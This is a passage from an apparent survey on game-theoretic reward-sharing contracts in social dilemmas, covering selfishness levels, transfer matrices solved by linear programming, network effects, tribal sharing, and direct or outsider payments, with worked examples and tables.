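For n players who each keep a share s of their rewards, the same calculation gives a total harvest of ns/(1 + ns). Selfish players harvest n/(n + 1), so the group behaves like ns selfish players. Twenty selfish players obtain only 18% of the best possible welfare. If they keep half of their rewards, they act like ten selfish players and obtain 33%. If they keep a tenth, they act like two and obtain 89%. Large groups have far more to gain from sharing than small ones, but most of the gain comes after players give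 away more than half of their rewards.

The infinite threshold also depends on players being able to make arbitrarily small changes. If two players can harvest only in steps of 0.05, α is 4 and they can keep about 56% of their rewards. With steps of 0.01, α rises to 24 and the share falls to 51%. Yet the possible gain from overharvesting barely changes. When one player harvests the optimal 1/4, the other can gain at most 12.5% of its reward by overharvesting, however small the steps are.

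Partial sharing does not always help, though. Bertrand competition, in which two firms set prices and the cheaper one serves the whole market, also has an infinite selfishness level. If the firms charge the same price and make a joint profit of 100, each gets 50. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes nearly all of the 100 and keeps a fraction s of it, so undercutting pays whenever s is above 1/2. Two firms that keep 60% of their profits therefore still compete the price down to cost, as they would without a contract. Partial sharing recovers none of the loss in Bertrand competition but most of it in the commons, even though the two games have the same selfishness level.

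Apt and Schäfer suggest replacing the single number with a curve that shows, for each α, how far the best equilibrium falls short of the optimum. The commons table contains four points on such a curve.

In the two market games, social welfare excludes what customers lose, because customers are not players. Firms that share profits in Cournot competition produce less and charge more, as a cartel would.

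### Whether every equilibrium becomes good

Even when an optimal equilibrium exists, players may end up in a worse one, so a stricter standard would require every equilibrium to be optimal. In symmetric games with two players, two actions and joint cooperation as the only best outcome, this amounts to requiring that cooperation be dominant, at least for equilibria in which players don't randomise. Cooperation must be the better reply to a cooperator, or joint cooperation would not be an equilibrium. It must also be the better reply to a defector, or joint defection would be an equilibrium.

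With more actions, the stricter standard can be impossible to meet. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims match, each receives that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains a bonus and the higher claimant loses the same amount. With a bonus of 2, each traveller wants to claim one less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Apt and Schäfer calculate a selfishness level of (bonus − 1)/2, which is 1/2 here and again corresponds to s = 3/4.

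Suppose the travellers keep 70%. If both claim 100, neither gains by undercutting the other any more. The same is true if both claim 50. Undercutting by 1 brings 0.7 × 51 + 0.3 × 47 = 49.8, and claiming more brings 0.7 × 48 + 0.3 × 52 = 49.2, both less than 50. Every matching pair of claims is now an equilibrium, 99 in all, with totals from 4 to 200. Sharing has made the best outcome an equilibrium, but the worst outcome is still one too. It would remain one even under equal division, because a traveller whose partner claims 2 cannot raise the total by claiming more.

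Apt and Schäfer reject the stricter standard because it would often give an infinite level to games without any conflict. In their example, two players earn 1 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. The players want exactly the same thing, but if both choose B, neither can do better by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium for every α. The example is a good reason not to use the stricter standard to measure conflict of interest. But players can still get stuck at B, which matters to anyone trying to predict what they will do.

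### How sharing can make the worst equilibrium worse

Sharing can also create bad equilibria where there were none. Two examples show this, one from Apt and Schäfer and one from Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*. Both can be described using firms that rent warehouses. An old warehouse costs 3 to rent and a new one costs 1, and firms in the same warehouse split the rent equally.

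First suppose that firm A cannot leave the old warehouse but firm B can use either. The total rent is lowest, at 3, if B joins A and each pays 1.5. A selfish B would rather rent the new warehouse alone for 1, which saves B 0.5 but makes A pay 1.5 more, raising the total to 4. If the firms exchange costs so that each bears at most three quarters of its own, B has no reason to leave A, and the total rent stays at its lowest.

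Now suppose A can move as well. The best outcome is for both firms to use the new warehouse, at a total cost of 1. Selfish firms will end up there, because it is the only equilibrium. But if the firms share costs as before, staying together in the old warehouse becomes an equilibrium too. Moving alone still saves B 0.5 and costs A an extra 1.5, so the more B cares about A's costs, the less it wants to move. Equal division doesn't help either, since the first firm to leave raises the total cost from 3 to 4.

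Chen and colleagues measure such effects for whole classes of games. In congestion games, players choose resources such as roads or servers, and the delay on a resource grows with the number of users. In fair cost-sharing games, users split a fixed cost, as in the warehouse example. They use both the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the optimum, and the price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium instead. Both are ratios of total cost here, so 1 is ideal and larger numbers are worse. Chen and colleagues' altruism parameter is the relative weight w.

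| Class of games | Worst equilibrium, in the worst game | Best equilibrium, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion games with linear delays | (5 + 4w)/(2 + w), rising from 2.5 to 3 | 2/(1 + w), falling from 2 to 1 |
| Fair cost sharing among n players | n/(1 − w), rising from n without limit | (1 − w)Hₙ + w, falling from Hₙ to 1 |
| Linear congestion, each player picks one resource from the same list | 4/(3 + w), falling from 4/3 to 1 | 4/(3 + w) |

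Hₙ stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Caragiannis and colleagues proved the two price-of-anarchy formulas for congestion games in 2010. Chen and colleagues added the result for cost sharing and showed that the first formula limits the cost of more than Nash equilibria. It also limits the long-run average cost when players adjust their choices over time, if no player would have done noticeably better by always choosing the same action.

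The first two rows show the same pattern as the warehouses. Players who care about one another are less willing to make a move that hurts others, even if it would be the first step towards something better for everyone. As a result, more outcomes become stable, including some very good and some very bad ones.

In the third row, sharing improves even the worst equilibrium, but only if players do not randomise. If ten players each pick one of ten identical servers at random, their expected total delay is 19, compared with 10 if they spread out evenly. Picking at random is an equilibrium for every value of w, because each player expects all the servers to be equally crowded. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and its impact on the price of anarchy*, report a similar improvement in the worst equilibrium for games with a continuum of tiny users.

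These formulas describe the worst game in each class, and the worst game can change with w. In the cost-sharing example, Chen and colleagues set the expensive facility's cost at n/(1 − w), so each weight gives a different game. A rising ratio therefore does not show that more sharing would harm a particular group. *Internalization of social cost in congestion games* (2021) examines the separate question of whether a greater weight on social cost necessarily raises welfare at equilibrium. The warehouse example with two free firms shows that a fixed game's set of equilibria can get worse, though firms that start in the new warehouse would stay there.

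This problem does not arise in games that fit Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma. In those games, cooperating raises total welfare whatever the others do, so giving more weight to the others' rewards, up to equal weights, never makes a player who prefers to cooperate prefer to defect. The warehouse example does not meet this condition because moving to the new warehouse raises the total cost if the other firm stays behind.

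### Games repeated a known number of times

Willis and colleagues' claim that s* stays the same in a finitely repeated game also depends on what stable means. They show by backward induction that, if the players keep less than s*, cooperating throughout is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. They do not show that cooperating throughout is dominant, which would require it to be best against every strategy the other player might use.

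When the Prisoner's Dilemma is played twice with s = 0.7, cooperating throughout is not dominant, even though s is below the one-round threshold of 3/4. Suppose the opponent cooperates in round one, but cooperates in round two only if the player defected in round one. A player who always cooperates earns 3 and then 1.2, or 4.2 in total. A player who defects first and then cooperates earns 2.8 and then 3, or 5.8 in total. Against this opponent, cooperating throughout does at least as well only if the player keeps no more than half of its own reward.

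With three rounds, no share from full self-interest to equal division, inclusive, makes unconditional cooperation dominant. Suppose the opponent cooperates in rounds two and three only if the player defected in round one. Under equal division (s = 1/2), always cooperating earns 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, while defecting once and then cooperating earns 2 + 3 + 3 = 8.

Under these contracts, such an opponent would earn more by cooperating in the last round whatever had happened before, so backward induction rules it out. The claim is correct for the Prisoner's Dilemma if stability means subgame perfection. But the players then have to trust one another to act rationally in later rounds, and dominance was appealing because it didn't require that trust.

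Above the threshold, repetition can also matter if a single round has more than one equilibrium. In Chicken played three times without any sharing, the players can agree to cooperate in round one and then take turns defecting, which gives each of them 4 + 1 = 5 over the last two rounds. If one of them defects in round one, the other defects in both remaining rounds, and the cheat earns only 1 + 1 = 2 in them. Cheating therefore gains 1 in round one but loses 3 afterward, so both players cooperate in round one. The threshold s* still marks where cooperation becomes the only reasonable choice, but some cooperation is possible above it.

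Apt and Schäfer also use subgame perfection for games in which players take turns. In the centipede game, two players alternately decide whether to stop or to let the total grow. If they are selfish, the first player stops at once and they earn 1 and 0. If nobody stops, they earn 6 and 5. The last decision is critical. The second player can stop and earn 6, leaving the first player 4, or continue and earn 5. Stopping gains the second player 1 and reduces the total from 11 to 10, so the selfishness level is 1 and each player can keep two thirds of its own reward.

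If the players do not know when the game will end, they have no final round to reason backwards from. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is then an equilibrium without any sharing if each player threatens to defect for ever after the other's first defection, and the chance of another round is always at least one in three. Defecting in every round also remains an equilibrium, so strategic play adds cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones, as Willis and colleagues point out.

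### When welfare is not a sum

The amount of sharing also depends on which outcome counts as best. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of rewards with proportional fairness, which is the sum of the logarithms of the rewards. Doubling a small reward then counts as much as doubling a large one. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own reward plus w times the logarithms of the others' rewards.

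Like Apt and Schäfer, they require only that joint cooperation be an equilibrium. Let R be the reward for joint cooperation, T the reward for defecting against a cooperator, and S the reward for cooperating with a defector. If T is greater than R, the smallest sufficient weight in a two-player dilemma is

w = log(T/R)/log(R/S)

With ordinary welfare, it would be (T − R)/(R − S).

The logarithm requires positive rewards, so we add 1 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The required weight is then log(5/4)/log(4/1), or about 0.16, compared with 1/3 for the sum. Cooperation is easier to sustain because defection cuts the partner's reward from 4 to 1, which is a large loss on a logarithmic scale. If the players each receive another 99, the same loss is a much smaller fraction of the partner's reward, and the required weight rises to about 0.33.

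Adding a fixed income changes only the logarithmic threshold, while multiplying one player's rewards by a constant changes only the ordinary one. Agents with logarithmic preferences therefore don't need a common currency, but they do need a meaningful zero. Two parties could not adopt Xu and colleagues' weight simply by signing a contract to exchange fixed shares of their rewards, because the weight describes what agents care about, and such a contract redistributes rewards, not their logarithms.

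## Choosing who shares with whom

Reward exchange treats all co-players alike. A villager whose harvest depends only on logging in the plots next door still gives wood to people on the far side of the forest. If players can choose how much to give each co-player, they can often keep more for themselves.

### The transfer matrix

Willis and colleagues write such an agreement as a transfer matrix T. The entry tᵢⱼ is the share of player i's reward that goes to player j, and tᵢᵢ is the share that player i keeps. No entry is negative and every row adds up to 1. Row i therefore lists what player i gives, and column i lists what it receives, so its reward after the transfers is

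rᵢ′ = t₁ᵢr₁ + t₂ᵢr₂ + … + tₙᵢrₙ

The paper writes this as r′ = T r, which would compute each player's new reward from a row of T, but its worked examples use the columns. A column can add up to more or less than 1, because a player may receive larger or smaller shares than it gives. Reward exchange is the special case where T has s on the diagonal and (1 − s)/(n − 1) everywhere else.

Suppose that cooperating costs player i an amount k and gives bⱼ to each other player j. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

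tᵢᵢ × k ≤ the sum of tⱼᵢ × bⱼ over the other players j

A stake in another player's reward motivates player i only to the extent that player i can affect that reward. Players who want help should therefore offer shares to those who can help them.

Many matrices can make cooperation dominant. Willis and colleagues compare them by their smallest diagonal entry, which is the share kept by the player who keeps the least. The general self-interest level, g*, is the highest value of this entry among these matrices. It is never below the equal-sharing threshold s*, since the players can always choose equal shares.

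### Helping one player or two

Two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma show when the extra freedom is useful. In both, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator provides 3 to others. The cooperator gives 1.5 to each co-player in the symmetrical version, but gives all 3 to one co-player in the cyclical version, where player 1 helps player 2, player 2 helps player 3, and player 3 helps player 1. In both games, each player earns 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, and s* is 3/5.

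In the symmetrical game, g* is also 3/5, and reward exchange is one way to reach it:

| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From player 1** | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| **From player 2** | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| **From player 3** | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

In the cyclical game, g* rises to 3/4:

| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From player 1** | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
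| **From player 2** | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| **From player 3** | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Only player 2 benefits when player 1 cooperates, so player 2 gives player 1 a quarter of its reward. Player 1 then bears three quarters of a cost of 1 and receives a quarter of a benefit of 3, which exactly offsets its share of the cost. Under reward exchange, player 1 would also hold a stake in player 3's reward, but player 1 cannot affect that reward, so the stake gives it no reason to cooperate.

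Rearranging the transfers doesn't help in the symmetrical game, because a share of one co-player's reward motivates a player just as much as the same share of the other's. If each player keeps g, the shares they receive from others average 1 − g, since every share received is a share somebody gave. Cooperation therefore requires g ≤ 1.5 × (1 − g), so g is at most 3/5. The players can still choose where the shares go, as long as each column adds up to 1. For example, each could give 2/5 to a single co-player.

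### Calculating the best contract

For any game that fits the definition of a social dilemma, g* is the solution of a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the entries of T and a number z:

**Maximise** z, subject to

- tᵢᵢ ≥ z for every player i
- 0 ≤ tᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair, with every row adding up to 1
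- Σⱼ tⱼᵢ rⱼ(i defects) ≤ Σⱼ tⱼᵢ rⱼ(i cooperates), for every player i and every combination of the others' actions

The first line makes z a lower bound on what each player keeps, so maximising z raises the smallest diagonal entry. The last line requires that no player gains by defecting after the transfers. Each player can face 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the others' actions, so there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ such conditions, or 12 for three players. These conditions allow ties between cooperating and defecting, so players who want cooperation to be strictly better must keep slightly less than g*.

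Willis and colleagues test the method on a three-player game with no pattern in its payoffs. Three temptations turn out to determine the answer:

| Who is tempted | What the others do | Gain from defecting | Loss to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2 cooperates, 3 defects | 7 | 4 each |
| Player 2 | both cooperate | 3 | 7, all borne by player 1 |
| Player 3 | both cooperate | 5 | 8, all borne by player 1 |

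With equal sharing, player 1's temptation sets the limit, and s* is 8/(8 + 2 × 7), or 0.364. With unequal sharing, players 2 and 3 can direct their transfers mainly to player 1, and g* is 0.487. Player 1 is still the limiting player, but now because it alone has to motivate both of the others. If everyone keeps g, player 1 must give 3g/7 to player 2 and 5g/8 to player 3. These transfers and the g it keeps must sum to 1, so g × (1 + 3/7 + 5/8) = 1, which gives g = 0.487.

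The calculation becomes slow as the number of players grows. Willis and colleagues timed it on a laptop, using a game in which players divide a common total according to their weights and a player doubles its weight by defecting. The solver took 0.02 seconds for 8 players and 86 seconds for 17, a game with over 1.1 million incentive conditions. They estimate that each additional player roughly triples the time. Even listing the rewards of a 30-player game takes more than 30 billion numbers.

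These limits apply to games without exploitable structure. If the reward a player gives up by cooperating and the benefits to the others don't depend on what the others do, all of that player's conditions reduce to one, and the program stays manageable for much larger groups. Markov games are harder because they have no table of rewards to start from. In their later work on those games, Willis and colleagues use equal sharing, which leaves only one number to find.

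### How the network changes the result

To see how the pattern of influence matters in larger groups, Willis and colleagues place the players on networks. Linked players play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each player chooses a single action for all of its games. There are four networks:

- **Cyclical:** the players form a ring, and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour.
- **Symmetrical:** everyone plays everyone else, with each game counting equally and the weights adding up to 1.
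- **Circular:** everyone plays everyone else around a ring, but the stakes halve with each step of distance. A game between immediate neighbours has weight 1/2, a game between players two steps apart has weight 1/4, and so on.
- **Tycoon:** one player, the tycoon, plays everyone else, and the others play only the tycoon. The tycoon's reward is the sum over all its games.

In a game with weight 1, a cooperator gives the other player c and a defector gains d. The equal-sharing threshold is still c/(c + d(n − 1)) in all four networks, but the general level differs. The numbers below use c = 3 and d = 1.

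| Network | g* | 5 players | 20 players | Very many players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical | c/(c + d) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Circular | falls to c/(c + 4d) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Symmetrical | c/(c + d(n − 1)) | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Tycoon | c/(c + d(n − 1)) | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0 |

Chicken and Stag Hunt follow the same pattern. With the same c and d, players in the cyclical network can keep 2/3 at any group size, and players in a large circular network can keep 1/3.

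In a very large ring, the weights of a player's games add up to 2, so cooperating lowers the player's own reward by 2d. It raises each immediate neighbour's reward by c/2. If everyone keeps a fraction g of their reward and splits the rest equally between their two neighbours, a cooperator loses 2dg and gets back (1 − g) × c/2, half from each neighbour. These are equal when g = c/(c + 4d), which is the circular limit.

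Half of the benefit from a player's cooperation goes to players beyond its immediate neighbours. These players give it nothing in return, and they don't need to, because its neighbours already provide enough incentive. A promise of 1% of a player's reward would also motivate someone two steps away only half as much as it would motivate an immediate neighbour. Since each player has only 1 − g to give, it does best to give all of it to the players whose choices matter most to it.

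Group size alone is a poor guide to how much sharing a group needs. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* concludes from the results above that the general self-interest level stays stable as the group grows if players mainly affect a fixed neighbourhood, but tends to zero if each player's number of connections grows too.

The tycoon has to motivate all nineteen other players with shares of a single reward. Each of them needs a stake in the tycoon's reward equal to d/c times the share it keeps of its own reward, and together these stakes take up most of what the tycoon earns. The most connected player can therefore limit how much of their own rewards all the players keep, even though each of the others has only one relationship.

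*Equity Pay In Networked Teams* (2023) examines a related problem in which an employer motivates workers with shares of a team's output. The employer may do best by giving some workers no equity, and those workers then make no effort. Willis and colleagues rule out that option by requiring everyone to cooperate. If a few players are very hard to motivate, a group that tolerated their defection might keep more of its rewards and lose only a little welfare.

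Willis and colleagues also suggest that the best matrices may tend to contain many zeros, so that players need to transfer rewards to only a few others. Having fewer transfers would help if each one had a fixed cost. Even in the symmetrical network, twenty players need only 20 transfers instead of 380 if each gives 19/22 of its reward to a single co-player. But this does not reduce the amount they transfer, and it makes each player's income depend heavily on one other player. The evidence that zeros are common is also limited, since two of the four networks have strong local influence by design, and Willis and colleagues leave the question open.

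### When help does not flow both ways

Because players can transfer rewards, they can support cooperation even when nobody can return a favour in kind. Suppose player A can give player B a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, but B has no way to help A. If B gives A a quarter of its reward and A keeps three quarters of its own, A has enough reason to help.

Elliott and Golub (2021), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, study what people can achieve by trading effort alone. In their model, A and B could not both gain, because A gains only if others help A in return. They draw a network whose links show how much each person values another's effort relative to their own. They prove that everyone can gain by moving away from zero effort only if the network's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. This eigenvalue depends on cycles of help, and it is zero in a network without any cycles, however large the individual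 benefits are.

In one of their examples, the fourth of four people provides the smallest benefits but is the only one the others cannot do without, because every cycle passes through that person. By the same reasoning, every member of the cyclical network is essential to trading favours, while any one member of the three-player symmetrical game could leave and the other two could still gain. Reward transfers remove the need for a cycle, as long as the person who benefits can commit to rewarding the person who helps.

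### The danger of sharing only within a group

The best transfers are between players who affect one another. People may instead share with family or colleagues, which can be worse than not sharing at all. *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare* (Han, Soloviev and Wang, 2019) studies players who care equally about everyone in their own tribe and not at all about anyone else. These players make the same choices as they would if each tribe pooled its rewards and divided them equally.

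In one of their examples, four people choose between two clubs and benefit only from friends in the same club. Each person has one friend in their own tribe, worth 1 to each of the pair, and one friend in the other tribe, worth 2 to each. If they all joined the same club, everyone would get 3. If each tribe has its own club, everyone gets 1. A selfish person would then switch clubs, gaining 2 and losing 1. A tribal person also counts the 1 lost by the friend left behind, so has no reason to move. The group can remain stuck at a third of the possible total.

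The same effect appears in congestion games. Han and colleagues prove that total delay in the worst equilibrium can reach 4 times the optimum if players care only about their tribe, compared with 2.5 times if they are selfish and 3 times if they care equally about everyone. They also cite a bound of 17/3, or about 5.7, for players who care about their neighbours in an arbitrary social network.

These are worst cases over many games, and neither the club game nor congestion games fit Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma. A contract calculated with the linear program avoids the problem because the incentive conditions cover every situation a player could face. The results show the risk of copying the shape of such a contract, with its few transfers to nearby players, without checking whom each player affects.

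Other researchers have used matrices or networks to describe how much players care about one another. In *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, Bilò (2013) gives each player a separate weight on every other player's payoff and asks when there is an equilibrium in which no player randomises. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) trained learning agents that cared about all their neighbours, only those with whom they formed a triangle, or only those who linked them to the most central agent. This choice changed how aggressively agents behaved in a harvesting game and how much effort they put into cleaning up shared pollution in another game. In both models, players care about others' rewards but do not transfer any, so the weights need not add up to 1.

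### Too Many Cooks in Prison

The linear program can also make a different outcome dominant if universal cooperation isn't the best one. In the tax game from the previous section, which Willis and colleagues call Too Many Cooks in Prison, the total payoff is highest with exactly one evader. Its payoffs are those of the symmetrical three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, except that everyone loses 1 if all three take the same action.

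Equal sharing cannot make a best outcome dominant here. The players are in identical positions before and after the contract, so an action that is dominant for one is dominant for all. This is why the contract with s = 3/5 did not determine which player would be the evader.

Unequal transfers remove the ambiguity if the players agree in advance who will evade. For player 1, the best matrix is:

| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
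|---|---|---|---|
| **From player 1** | 3/11 | 4/11 | 4/11 |
| **From player 2** | 0 | 3/11 | 8/11 |
| **From player 3** | 0 | 8/11 | 3/11 |

Player 1 receives no share of the others' rewards and so has no reason to pay taxes for their benefit. Players 2 and 3 each hold a larger stake in the other's reward than in their own, so paying is their dominant strategy. The drawback is that every player keeps only 3/11 (27%) of their own reward. Player 1, the evader, ends up with 1.09 and the others with 2.95 each, so the evader's position is no longer attractive.

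So little is left because dominance requires players 2 and 3 to prefer paying even when player 1 mistakenly pays, although the group would then be better off if one of them evaded. The contract could ignore this case if they trusted player 1 to evade, which is at least as good for player 1 as paying, whatever the others do. Each player could then keep 9/13 (69%) of their own reward if player 1 gave 2/13 to each of the others, and they gave 4/13 to each other and nothing to player 1. Player 1 would get 2.77 and the others 2.12 each.

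A group that can agree on who will evade can probably also rely on that person to do it, so the larger figure seems more relevant in practice. Under either contract, the players must agree on roles before they sign, so unequal transfers move the coordination problem from the game to the negotiation, where talking may solve it.

### Reward that no incentive requires

A player sometimes has to give away more reward than it takes to motivate the others, because it would want to defect if it kept the surplus. Willis and colleagues call this surplus "excess reward". It appears when the rows of the matrix are allowed to add up to less than 1 and some of a player's reward is left without a recipient.

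The tycoon network produces a lot of excess reward. With six players, c = 3 and d = 1, every player keeps 3/8 of their own reward. The tycoon gives 1/8 to each of the other five, and 1/8 from each of them is enough to motivate the tycoon. Those five each have half their reward left over, which they can give to any other player without changing g*.

Their choice greatly affects who earns what. If all the excess goes to the tycoon, then under full cooperation the tycoon ends up with 15 and the others with 3 each, the same as before the transfers. If the small players split it equally among themselves, the tycoon gets 7.5 and they get 4.5 each. With twenty players, the tycoon gets 57 under the first arrangement and 10.4 under the second. Without a contract, the tycoon in that larger game would earn 19 even if everyone defected, so it would have good reason to refuse the equal split.

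### Equal incomes from unequal players

Willis and colleagues construct another example by tripling player 1's rewards in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. They call it Scaled-PD.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 9, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | just under 12, 0 | 3, 1 |

Player 1's reward for defecting against a cooperator is set slightly below 12 so that joint cooperation has the highest total. By defecting, player 1 gains about 3 and reduces player 2's reward by exactly 3, so it will cooperate only if its stake in player 2's reward is at least as large as the share it keeps of its own. Both players can therefore keep at most 1/2 of their own rewards. Player 2 gains 1 by defecting and reduces player 1's reward by about 9, so a stake of 1/18 in player 1's reward would be enough to make it cooperate. The other 8/18 that player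 1 gives away isn't needed to motivate player 2, but no one else can receive it. Both players end up with 6, although player 1 earned 9 and player 2 earned 3.

Some people would call that fair, but player 1 could object that it contributed most of the income. Willis and colleagues suggest that player 1 might propose a contract in which it keeps 2/3 of its own reward and player 2 keeps all of its own. Player 1 then defects, player 2 cooperates, and they end up with about 8 and 4, a negligibly lower total.

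This alternative shows a weakness in g* as a measure of how hard cooperation is. The players can each keep 90% of their own rewards if they aim for player 1 to defect and player 2 to cooperate, but only 50% if they aim for joint cooperation. A tiny change in one reward decides which outcome is best, and so whether the group appears to need a lot of sharing or very little. When several outcomes have nearly the same total, it makes sense to calculate the threshold for each. Less sharing isn't necessarily fairer, since the 90% contract leaves player 1 with 10.8 and player 2 with 1.2.

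### Making the division fairer

Willis and colleagues leave fairness for future work but suggest two ways to address it. One is to use g* only to measure how easy cooperation is and to assess fairness separately, perhaps with the Shapley value. This is a player's average contribution to the group's total over all the orders in which the players could join. If each player in Scaled-PD would earn its joint-defection reward alone, the Shapley values are 7 for player 1 and 5 for player 2. These values depend on what each player is assumed to earn alone, which may be disputed. A separate fairness score also does not show how to reach a fairer division.

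They also suggest adding a party they call the lawyer, who collects the excess and distributes it among those who cooperated, according to a rule agreed beforehand. In Scaled-PD, the basic transfers leave 6 for player 1, 2 for player 2 and 4 for the lawyer. If the players want player 1 to earn twice as much as player 2, the lawyer gives 2 to each, so they end up with 8 and 4. Player 1 can recover some of its own excess without being tempted to defect, because a defector gets nothing from the lawyer.

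The lawyer solves the problem in this example, but gives up one of the main advantages of sharing rewards, which is that the players need to know only what everyone earned. Now someone must also determine who cooperated. This is simple in a game with two actions, but much harder in a forest where villagers can log a little more or a little less. The rule must also specify what happens to the excess if nobody cooperates, since returning it to the defectors would weaken the incentives.

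Players can often do without a lawyer by accepting a lower minimum share. If every row of the matrix is the same, each player receives a fixed fraction of the group's total, so each wants that total to be as large as possible. The fractions do not have to be equal. In Scaled-PD, giving player 1 three quarters of both rewards and player 2 one quarter restores the original division of 9 and 3. The next table compares the options that lead both players to cooperate.

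| Contract | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Smallest share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least sharing | 6 | 6 | 1/2 |
| Least sharing with a lawyer | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Fixed fractions of 7/12 and 5/12 | 7 | 5 | 5/12 |
| Fixed fractions of 3/4 and 1/4 | 9 | 3 | 1/4 |

The final rewards under full cooperation are linear in the entries of T, so a target division of the rewards can be added to the linear program as another constraint. The solution then shows how much more the players have to share to reach that division. This method requires no information about who cooperated, so it is a better first remedy than the lawyer unless transfers are expensive.

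Even when the minimum transfer is low or the division looks fair, some players might do better with a separate agreement of their own. Elliott and Golub study Lindahl outcomes among people who trade effort. In a Lindahl outcome, each person faces personal prices for the others' efforts and for their own, and at those prices everyone prefers the same set of efforts. No subgroup can then make all its members better off by leaving, if those left behind respond by making no effort. This standard fits the villagers' problem well if they can vary how much they log, but it doesn't directly give a transfer matrix for players who choose between two fixed actions.

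## Payments tied to actions, and whether players would offer them

Sharing rewards encourages a player to cooperate only indirectly, by giving it a share of the benefit to others. Players who can observe one another's actions can also pay for cooperation directly. In the example Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does, so a promised payment of just over 1 for cooperating makes cooperation dominant.

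If both players make this promise and both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 3. With promises of exactly 1, a cooperator facing a defector gets 0 + 1 = 1 and the defector gets 4 − 1 = 3. These are the same rewards as when both players keep three quarters of what they earn, so the two contracts create identical incentives in this game.

In larger groups, direct payments require players to give away a smaller share of their reward than reward exchange does. A direct payment has to cover only k, the reward a player gives up by cooperating. The benefit to the others, B, limits how much they would be willing to pay, but it doesn't change how much they need to pay. In the twenty-player Prisoner's Dilemma where a cooperator gives up 1 and provides 3 to the others in total, suppose each player promises 1/19 to every other player who cooperates. When all cooperate, each pays out 1, a third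 of the 3 it earns, and gets 1 back. Under reward exchange, each would have to pass on 86%. With two players, reward exchange requires slightly less than direct payments, since each player passes on 0.75 instead of 1.

Like the lawyer's rule in the previous section, though, direct payments require somebody to check who cooperated.

### Who makes the first offer

Players can make their promises one after the other. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (Goranko and Turrini, 2013) works through the same Prisoner's Dilemma with offers of 2. If the first player promises 2 for the second player's cooperation, the second player cooperates while the first still defects, and both get 2 instead of 1. The second player can then do better by making the same offer, after which both cooperate and get 3.

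The first player does even better with a smaller offer. If it promises 1.01 and defects, it ends up with 2.99 and the second player gets 1.01. The second player then has even more reason to make an offer of its own.

Players sometimes lose by being the first to offer a payment. In *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (Goranko and Turrini, 2018), two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. A player who plans to defect would have to pay the other more than 3 to cooperate. This would leave the payer with less than 2, compared with 3 from mutual defection, so neither player wants to offer first. Goranko and Turrini propose a conditional offer, which takes effect only if the other player makes a matching one. If each player offers the other just over 3 for cooperating, cooperation is dominant and each gets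 4.

That game does not meet the first condition for a social dilemma, since a lone cooperator lowers the total from 6 to 5. When the condition holds, B is greater than k. In a two-player game where defection is dominant, a player can therefore always gain by paying the other's k and collecting B, even if the other player pays nothing in return.

### When an outsider pays

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outsider who wants players to behave in a certain way but cannot change the rules, forbid actions or collect fines. The outsider can only promise payments that depend on what everybody does, and the players must believe the promises. Monderer and Tennenholtz ask how much the outsider will actually have to pay if players avoid dominated actions.

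Let z be the outcome the outsider wants, and let uᵢ be player i's reward. The cost is

k(z) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

where xᵢ is any action player i could take and z₋ᵢ means that the others play their parts in z. Each bracket is the most that player i could gain by being the only one to deviate. (This k is the outsider's total bill, not one cooperator's sacrifice.)

The outsider has to match these gains, or z would not be an equilibrium. It also has to make each player's part in z worthwhile when others don't play theirs, which might require promising very large payments. But if the promises make each player's part in z dominant, everyone plays their part, and the outsider never has to pay what it promised for other outcomes.

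The outsider can therefore secure an outcome that is already an equilibrium without paying anything, or by paying a token amount if a player is indifferent and the outsider wants that player to strictly prefer it. In Stag Hunt, the outsider can promise 1.01 to anyone who hunts while the other forages. A lone hunter would then get 1.01 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from foraging. This makes hunting dominant, so both players hunt and the outsider pays nobody.

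Getting mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma costs the outsider 2, because each player could gain 1 by defecting against a cooperator and so must be paid 1 when both cooperate. The outsider must also promise 1 to a player who cooperates against a defector, but never pays it. Chicken also costs 2, because each player can again gain 1 by defecting against a cooperator. Like the selfishness level, this measure counts only what players could gain by leaving the best outcome, so the cost for Stag Hunt is 0.

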